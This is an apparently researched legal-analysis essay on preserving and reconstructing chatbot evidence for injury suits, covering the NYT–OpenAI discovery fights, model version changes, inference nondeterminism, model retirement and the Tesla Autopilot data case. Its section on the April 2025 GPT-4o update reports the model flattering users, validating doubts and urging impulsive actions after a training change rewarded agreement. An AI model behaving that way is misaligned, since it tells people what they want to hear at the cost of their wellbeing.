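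Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. He could overturn them only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, and he found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI had argued that searching for relevant chats would be less intrusive. Stein answered that no legal authority required Wang to choose the least burdensome method, according to the National Law Review.

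OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which a federal appeals court threw out an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls because the trial judge had not first limited it to relevant calls. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than the people on those calls, because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI kept them lawfully. That reasoning seems sound for chats that people keep in their accounts. It is less convincing for deleted chats, but the sample excluded deleted and temporary chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill's newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) notes, so Stein did not have to decide whether to order their disclosure.

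On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An injured user might also want logs from before a safeguard was added, to compare the model's behavior with and without it. Wang also found that Monaco, who had testified for OpenAI in January, was not properly prepared and that the pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" his questioning, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Monaco testified again in April, and Wang put off the publishers' request for sanctions.

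### The sanctions motion

The publishers renewed that request on July 9, 2026, in a motion that draws heavily on Monaco's second round of testimony. Much of that testimony is secret, so the public has to rely on the publishers' description of it.

The newspapers say that on at least 24 occasions after The Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer logs, making them unsearchable. They also accuse it of destroying billions of chats that users had deleted or chosen not to save, and virtually all the logs from its API, the interface through which other companies build products on its models. The missing API logs could be a serious problem for injured users, because if another company's chatbot harms someone, OpenAI may have no copy of the answer its model wrote.

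In their motion, the publishers unconvincingly treat compression and deletion as much the same offense. Rule 37(e) covers lost information, and compressed logs are not lost, since OpenAI recovered millions of them for the sample. Compression can still make evidence too expensive to use. The publishers say they asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles while the logs were still in the 30-day tables, before it compressed or deleted them. OpenAI told the court that it had no way to do this.

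The publishers' accusation about deletions after the May 2025 order is stronger. More than a million of the conversations they had chosen, about 5% of the sample, were gone before OpenAI produced the sample, and OpenAI replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Elsewhere in the motion, the publishers put the total at over two million, which is consistent with the other figures only if "over a million" means nearly 1.3 million. They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online.

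The publishers say these deletions happened while the order was in force. They chose the conversations in August, the duty to save newly deleted chats ended in late September, and they received the sample in December, so the date of each deletion matters. But even without the order, OpenAI would struggle to justify erasing conversations that its opponents had already chosen as evidence. In February 2026 Wang told the parties there was still an issue about "how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

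The sample arrived on December 15 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation if they were spread over all 20 million. OpenAI had used an AI tool and called the result "intentionally robust", but Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, but the publishers say it still hid some of their own names and web domains. Heavy redaction could do even more damage in an injury case, because a tool that removed medical details from Whitmer's chats to protect her privacy would also remove her evidence.

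The most serious allegation is that OpenAI denied having search tools it had already built. In May 2025 Monaco swore that OpenAI's systems had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say an internal program called Project Giraffe had been doing this kind of work for years. They say OpenAI had gathered 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023 and had another set of 10 million. Together these match the 88 million logs in Wang's March order.

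Before the motion, OpenAI had said that the Giraffe analysis addressed a question closely related to the publishers' but different from it, and that the extra conversations were not representative. It had also said in 2025 that it could run simple text searches on the last 30 days of chats, which would not work for all the publishers' articles or for the full archive. In May 2026 it added that the publishers had been able to inspect the set of 78 million for over a year. The publishers find this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's long opposition to producing the set.

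OpenAI may well be right that it couldn't search 60 billion compressed records, which is a much bigger job than searching 78 million prepared ones. But Monaco's statement covered any "large dataset of output logs", and if the Giraffe tools did what the publishers say, it is hard to see why he didn't mention them.

According to the motion, OpenAI told the publishers in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, and none about its classifiers. This should concern the families in the injury suits, who may need an OpenAI engineer to explain any self-harm scores they obtain.

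### What the publishers want, and OpenAI's reply

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations as evidence and to treat "substantial and systematic" regurgitation as proven. They also want the judge to tell the jury about these findings and make OpenAI pay some of their costs.

For the lost logs, the newspapers rely partly on Rule 37(e), under which the harshest penalties require an intent to deprive the other side of evidence. They also invoke Rule 37(b), which lets a court punish a party for disobeying its order, and cite New York decisions that applied the rule to negligence. An injured user who obtains a clear preservation order early could make the same argument if the developer violates it, without having to prove what the developer's employees intended.

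OpenAI opposed the publishers' sanctions motion in mid-August. It accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest discovery productions in American litigation. It also argued that the publishers had mischaracterized events and were complaining about routine practices in a hard-fought case, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey’s, 2026).

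The two sides have disagreed about lost data before. In November 2024 the publishers said OpenAI's engineers had erased the results of the publishers' searches from a machine used to inspect training data. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says The Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that the change wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive. It also accuses The Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

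*Griffith v. TikTok* is a helpful precedent for OpenAI on deletion in general. In 2024, a federal court in California declined to sanction TikTok for keeping its two-week retention period during a lawsuit, because a change would have cost millions of dollars and raised privacy concerns, and the company had offered sampled data. OpenAI can make similar arguments about cost and privacy, but its position is weaker than TikTok's to the extent that it disobeyed an explicit order.

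No ruling on the motion had appeared by October 30, 2026, the date of the latest entry in OpenAI's chronology of the case. By July the publishers had filed at least 14 motions and attended 11 hearings over these disputes. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, including one against Perplexity, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. Few injured users could pay even a small part of that.

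### Privacy and the right to delete

OpenAI's main objection to the 2025 order was that it overrode the choices of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI argued that users' privacy interest is strongest in the chats they delete, and compared the order to forbidding all Gmail users to delete email in case some message contained a copied article. Spark Innovations, a company that used ChatGPT, asked to join the case to protect its trade secrets.

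The objection is strong. By the publishers' own highest estimate, 99.994% of the conversations had no bearing on their claims. Hackers and lawyers in other cases also have reason to seek stored chats that people believe they have erased.

OpenAI also said the order made it harder to comply with privacy laws around the world. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many situations, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on. One exception applies where keeping the data is necessary for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". Another covers legal obligations, but only those under EU or member state law, so an order from a New York judge does not qualify by itself.

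The scope of the legal-claims exception depends on what counts as "necessary". It is hard to argue that OpenAI needed to keep every European's deleted chats when at most about one in 17,000 was relevant. The publishers could reply that nobody can tell which chats are relevant without searching them. The dispute over search tools therefore also matters for privacy, because a company that can search its 30-day tables for relevant chats has less reason to keep the rest.

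One person's injury claim fits the exception much more easily, because the developer would be keeping a single account's records for an identifiable dispute. Article 18 of the GDPR also lets people ask a company to keep personal data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. Whitmer, who was in Ohio, could not rely on that right.

The publishers called OpenAI's privacy argument "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Wang thought the concern was sincere, but found that users had enough protection because the sample was a tiny part of the whole, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order could restrict who saw the chats. OpenAI says it has also set up access controls to stop The Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

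These measures reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. OpenAI's process is not designed to remove private facts that don't name anyone, such as details of an illness or a trading strategy. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI also complains of a double standard, because Wang let The Times keep its own staff's chatbot logs private. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* notes that the publishers' reply on this dispute is sealed.

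Sampling and de-identification limit what the other side sees, but they don't settle how much a company has to keep. OpenAI addressed that question in May 2025 by offering two anonymized random samples, one of the chats it normally keeps and one that also included chats due for deletion, so that experts could check whether the deleted ones were different. The publishers turned this down. Wang later ordered a sampling exercise to test for lost evidence, but the lawyers blacked out the publishers' summary of the results.

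OpenAI also offered to preserve future chats from any account that the publishers could connect to relevant outputs. The offer was of little use to the publishers because they didn't know which accounts to name. An injured user can name the account, and a hold on that account alone would protect other users' privacy, though it would have to cover existing chats as well as future ones.

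## Changing model versions: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

A hold on one account preserves what the user and the chatbot wrote. An expert testing why the chatbot wrote what it did also needs the system that was running at the time, and the product name doesn't reliably identify that system. OpenAI offered GPT-4o in ChatGPT from May 2024 until February 2026, apart from a break in August 2025. In the first year, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

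### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. It also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognized that this behavior could endanger users' mental health.

The company had changed how it trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that this and its other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

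A shorter post from earlier that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, named one cause: too much attention to short-term feedback. In the fuller account of May 2, OpenAI was less sure. It had also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which carries facts about a user over from earlier chats. Each change had looked good by itself, but the company's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed in combination. OpenAI was still unsure a week after the release, even with its own training records, so a claimant who has to link one design decision to one answer will have a hard time. She might do better to argue that the finished version was defective, since OpenAI has publicly described what was wrong with it.

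Before release, the new version did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So within a week, a person who selected GPT-4o could have got the old version, the update, the update with a revised system prompt, or the old version again. The date of a chat narrows down the possibilities but may not identify which version the person got, because the release and rollback were gradual and the trial had given some people the update before April 24. OpenAI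 had not announced the update in advance, and it concedes that its release notes contained too little information.

Adam Raine, who used GPT-4o, died on April 11, about two weeks before the general release of this update. His parents need test results for the version he used that spring. The scores OpenAI published for GPT-4o in August 2025 are good evidence only to the extent that the version it tested behaved like his.

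### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

A model's answers can also get worse without retraining. In 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude degraded some of its answers for weeks. The year before, users had complained that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the model file never changes, that every server loads the same file and runs the same software, and that he could see nowhere drift might happen. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the reply. Clinton may well have been right about Claude 3.

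McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives Anthropic's explanation. From August 5, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming, much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first, about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. A routine change on August 29 to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

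The other two faults began around August 25. A wrong setting on one type of chip made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write code with syntax errors. New code also exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for those chips. The bug sometimes made the system ignore the most probable next word.

A harmed user can learn little about her own conversation from these percentages. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server, although the share of requests misrouted never exceeded 16%. On Amazon's cloud service, the share peaked at 0.18%. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too, so one user could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. To find out whether her own messages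 were misrouted, a user would need a record of which server handled each one.

Anthropic took weeks to confirm the complaints. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and that each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. The compiler bug could appear or vanish depending on which operations ran before it, or on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic undid the relevant change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not reproduced the bug in that model.

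Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company says this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions" they needed to find the bugs. A user's thumbs-down on a bad answer can therefore affect whether Anthropic's engineers can see it.

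The public notices also lagged. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed faults in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic added Opus 3 three days later. Someone who had received a garbled answer from Opus 4.1 in late August would have learned from the first notice only that Anthropic was still looking into such reports. The later postmortem confirmed that Opus 4.1 had been faulty from August 25 to 28.

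### Changes to prompts and settings

Editing a system prompt is a quicker way to change a chatbot. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to the system prompt and then started publishing Grok's prompts.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a more mundane edit. On April 16, 2026, the company instructed Claude Code to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. In March, it had also lowered the default amount of reasoning and introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier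 reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights did not change throughout this period. One user found the decline by auditing 6,852 saved sessions, which is much better evidence than a general impression that Claude had got worse. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had fully documented the causes, and rejected the suggestion that it had not been open with users.

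### What an expert needs for a rerun

Suppose Carol Whitmer's expert wants to rerun her April question about salt on the same system. The expert would start with the weights from the exact update in use the day she asked it, then load that day's system prompt.

The rerun must also give the model the rest of its original input, including the earlier messages in the chat, any custom instructions Whitmer had set, and whatever the memory feature had carried over. Memory is especially important here because it may or may not have included her March message about lisinopril. If her saved memories have changed since April, a rerun that uses the current ones would give the model different input from the original conversation.

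The expert also needs the sampling settings. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. If the chatbot searched the web before answering, the expert needs the pages it found in April, because the same search might now return different pages, such as an article about potassium and blood-pressure drugs. The serving software and chips must also match those used in April, since a compiler bug alone changed Claude's answers.

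Nearly all of this would have to come from the developer.

### Why the same input can give different answers

A model often gives different answers to the same input even at a temperature of zero, a setting that should prevent this because the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which researchers gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

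The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 100 quintillion and then subtracts 100 quintillion, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. It gets 0.1 if it subtracts 100 quintillion from 100 quintillion before adding the 0.1.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides up the additions in its calculations. The number of other people using the service at the time can slightly change the probabilities behind one person's answer. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can determine which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different token, and the answers can become more different as they go on.

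Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. A near-tie between "safe for most people" and "safe unless you take blood-pressure medicine" would matter much more.

When the researchers made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. The open-source group LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The group's software can also repeat an answer at temperatures above zero if the operator sets the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

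Matching the hardware is still necessary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, shows that the number and version of the graphics chips can change a model's responses. Reasoning models are particularly sensitive because a rounding difference in the first few tokens can lead to a different chain of thought.

A developer could make its future answers repeatable if it accepted slower responses. It would still have to record the seed and all the other inputs, and the change would not recover answers generated without it. Storing a copy of the answer is a much simpler way to prove what a user read.

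### What a thousand reruns can show

Reruns are better at showing how a version tends to behave. Suppose the expert asks Whitmer's question 1,000 times, and 120 of the answers recommend the salt substitute without a warning. That version gives the harmful answer about 12% of the time, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the previous version gave it only 30 times in 1,000, the update made the harmful answer about four times as common. This would be good evidence that the version had a design defect and that the developer could have found it by testing.

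It still wouldn't show what Whitmer read. Based on the reruns alone, there is an 88% chance that she did not get the harmful answer, and she has to prove that she more likely than not got it.

Her decision to buy the salt substitute may help her case. Suppose half of the people who get the harmful answer buy it, but only one in 20 of those who get a safer answer do. Out of 1,000 people who ask her question, 60 would buy it after the harmful answer and 44 after a safer one. About 58% of the buyers would have received the harmful answer, which is just enough. But these buying rates are invented, and the developer's lawyers would attack any real estimate of them.

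Even if none of the 1,000 reruns produces the harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or up to 3,000 harmful answers among a million people asking the same question. Reruns also test only the system that the expert has rebuilt. If Whitmer's question went to a faulty server, tests on servers without the fault could badly understate the danger she faced.

### Retired models and preserved weights

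Developers often withdraw a model from the public long before a trial. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It withdrew the model again on February 13, 2026, less than six months after the Raines sued. In announcing the withdrawal, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. Some business customers kept access to it in custom chatbots until April 3.

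Old GPT-4o conversations now continue on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. If a user reopens a chat in which GPT-4o gave her bad advice and repeats her question, a newer model will answer, so a safe answer does not show how GPT-4o behaved.

Outside programmers can still use two dated versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, through OpenAI's API until January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that shutdown, although its policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. An expert could use these versions for comparison, but both are older than the version that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI planned to remove a separate chat model, "chatgpt-4o-latest", from the API in February 2026.

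A name like that may refer to different models over time, even while it still works. OpenAI uses "chat-latest" for whichever model is newest in ChatGPT, and it changed which model the name refers to on October 7, 2026. If another company builds a chatbot on "chat-latest" and logs only that name, it will need the date of the response and OpenAI's records to work out which model answered.

In OpenAI's retirement policy, "shutdown" means that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API. The policy doesn't promise that OpenAI will keep the weights, but some customers may be able to get dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which OpenAI could provide only if it still had the weights. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones, and to explain their known limitations. Those announcements can help a claimant date a change,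 but if the change was released gradually, they won't establish which version she used.

Anthropic has made a firmer promise about weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it commits to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It describes this as a small, low-cost step. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. The weights would be just as useful in a lawsuit, although Anthropic does not give that as a reason for keeping them.

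The promise could matter soon after a model's release, because Anthropic has deprecated most of its models after about a year. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but paid users can still talk to the model and programmers can request access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company has not committed to keeping every retired model available in this way.

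Anthropic's commitment does not mention system prompts, serving software or access for people in a legal dispute. If Whitmer's chatbot was Claude, the weights should still exist when her case reaches discovery. Her expert would need Anthropic's permission or a court order to use them, and would also have to find out which system prompt was in use in April.

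## The Tesla crash data recovered in Benavides v. Tesla

Carol Whitmer's expert would depend on the developer for nearly everything needed to rerun a chatbot. The claimants in *Benavides v. Tesla* had another source of evidence because the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computer, which still held crash data.

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it. She died and he was seriously injured. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot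 Defects* notes that this was the first of the Autopilot cases with a third-party victim. Benavides Leon and Angulo did not own the car, so they had no owner's claim to its data.

### The collision snapshot

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs video and sensor readings into a single file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla's system unpacks the file, spreads the contents across its servers and indexes them under ID numbers for the computer and the trip, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla can use the data to make an "augmented video" showing what the car detected and was planning to do.

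McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes, according to trial transcripts cited in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that this is standard practice for Teslas. Unlinking marks a file for deletion, but the data can stay on the chip until the computer overwrites it. From that evening, Tesla had the only copy that anyone could open without forensic tools.

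### Five years without the data

The police were the first to ask Tesla for the data. Corporal David Riso, who was investigating the death, testified that he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. He said the lawyer told him to write a letter instead and dictated what to put in it. According to Electrek, Tesla then gave him call logs and an owner's manual but not the snapshot.

In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla withdrew that testimony after it found evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the claimants, explained that switching the computer on could start automatic processes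 such as software updates, which might have overwritten the unlinked file.

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. When the claimants asked for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and a diagnostic log. It could not find a snapshot under either ID number and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

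### The copy outside Tesla's control

In August 2024 the claimants obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested powering up the Autopilot computer to see what was on it. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the claimants, objected, saying he would suggest the same thing if he wanted to destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work from a forensic copy, which reproduces everything on the memory chip, including data marked for deletion.

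That October, in a Starbucks near the Miami airport, he found the missing data within minutes. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later admitted that it had held the data since before the lawsuit began.

The confirmation on the car's computer may have been as important to the claimants as the crash data, because it showed that Tesla's account of its own records was wrong. Nothing comparable exists for a chatbot. Adam Raine's devices held his conversations, but if OpenAI said it had never scored a message, no expert could disprove that by examining his phone.

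Crash victims may be losing this advantage. Greentheonly says Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today. Tesla has a legitimate reason for tighter controls, because they also protect owners from thieves and snoops, but they leave victims more dependent on the data on Tesla's servers.

### What the data showed

The claimants' experts used the recovered data to make their own augmented video. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the SUV. The claimants also said log data showed the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet. According to Electrek, the data showed that Autopilot was steering, that it never issued an alert telling McGee to take over immediately, and that the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering.

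Both sides played the video to support their case. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that McGee had time to react if he had been watching the road. The claimants' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

At 62 mph, a car covers about 91 feet per second. Stopping from that speed with hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 160 feet, and a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react to a warning travels another 136 feet before braking. A warning at 170 feet would therefore have come too late for McGee to stop, but a warning at 350 feet might have been early enough. On those rough figures, the radar log is better evidence for the claimants than the video.

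The recovered data doesn't settle whether the car was defective. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla (2025) argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, adds that a car designed to brake for hazards outside its lane would sometimes brake for hazards that weren't there and could be hit from behind.

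### A finding of negligence

The claimants asked the court to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. They alleged that someone at Tesla had deliberately tried to delete the snapshot from its servers. Tesla said it had made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent one.

In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled that Tesla had been negligent. She was not persuaded that it had willfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it, so Electrek's accusation of a cover-up goes further than her ruling. She ordered Tesla to pay the claimants' legal and expert costs for obtaining and analyzing the snapshot. Tesla may already have paid much of that amount.

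A harsher sanction would have required bad faith and prejudice. Bloom found no significant prejudice to the merits of the case because, three months before trial, the claimants had everything they had asked for. By recovering the data themselves, they had weakened their argument for a severe penalty. If they had not recovered it, they would probably never have learned there was anything to penalize. A company that searches carelessly therefore risks paying little more than a proper search would have cost, provided a judge believes it was only careless.

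Tesla has never fully explained why its search failed. Smith called the company "clumsy" and blamed a "perfect storm". According to a summary of a Law360 report, David Shoemaker, a manager on the Autopilot team, testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but that he did not know how or why. His account is hard to reconcile with Bloom's finding that the data was on Tesla's servers all along. Perhaps the index entries disappeared while the unpacked files remained.

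### The verdict and the appeal

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the claimants. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

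How much the missing data influenced the jury is disputed. Tesla complains that three witnesses testified only about the missing data. Judge Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data after the crash could not support punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that this handling showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects.

Tesla objects that strict liability depends on the car, and that losing a file afterward cannot make a car more dangerous. This objection is fair. The claimants' inference holds only if Tesla hid the data on purpose, and Bloom had already found too little evidence of that to justify severe sanctions.

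According to Tesla's motion, Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, told a reporter that the jury saw the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. The two safety experts in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) emphasized other causes, including Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

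Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in a decision made public on February 20, 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

Business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla on July 9. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the three states want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation if the verdict on liability stands. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The Chamber's brief presents two issues, liability under Florida law and the size of the punitive award. Neither is about the crash data,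 so the appeal may end without a ruling on how Tesla handled it.

### What an event data recorder leaves out

Nearly all new cars in the United States also have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of readings in a crash. A federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 563, sets minimum requirements for these recorders but does not require carmakers to install them. A recorder must save the car's speed, accelerator or throttle position, and braking twice a second for the five seconds before impact. It also saves the change in speed during the crash, whether the driver was wearing a seat belt, and when the front airbags deployed.

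In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) extended the recording period from five seconds to 20 and raised the rate to ten readings per second. It originally gave most carmakers until September 2027 to comply.

These recorders are much easier to read than a Tesla snapshot because carmakers must ensure that a tool for extracting the data is commercially available. An investigator doesn't need a hacker or the company's help. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee, and the owner in the Key Largo crash was McGee. Anyone else still generally needs that person's consent or a court's permission to access the data.

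The required readings do not include whether a driver-assistance system was on, what its cameras and radar detected, which warnings it gave or which software version it was running. A recorder that met only the minimum would have captured McGee's speed, his foot on the accelerator and the lack of braking, which helped Tesla, but not the radar detection, the map restriction or the absence of an urgent alert, which helped the claimants. The longer recording period will add detail about drivers' actions but not about the software.

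### Crash reports and the Cruise case

NHTSA collects some of that missing information through its Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, two years after the Key Largo crash. The order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Since the third amended version took effect in June 2025, companies have had five days, rather than one, to report a serious crash after learning of it. For driver-assistance systems like Autopilot, serious crashes are those that kill someone, send someone to the hospital, involve a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Companies that run driverless cars must also report some minor crashes each month.

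A report under the order is a form with a short narrative and does not include the recordings themselves. It can still help a claimant, because NHTSA's published tables have included columns for whether the company has video, recorder data or telematics (data that a car transmits). If Tesla had filed such a form in 2019 and marked that it had video and telematics, Angulo's lawyers would have had a public record to cite when the company said it could not find the snapshot.

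NHTSA's crash reporting system depends on companies filing truthful reports on time. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise had video of the dragging, but its first reports to NHTSA did not mention it.

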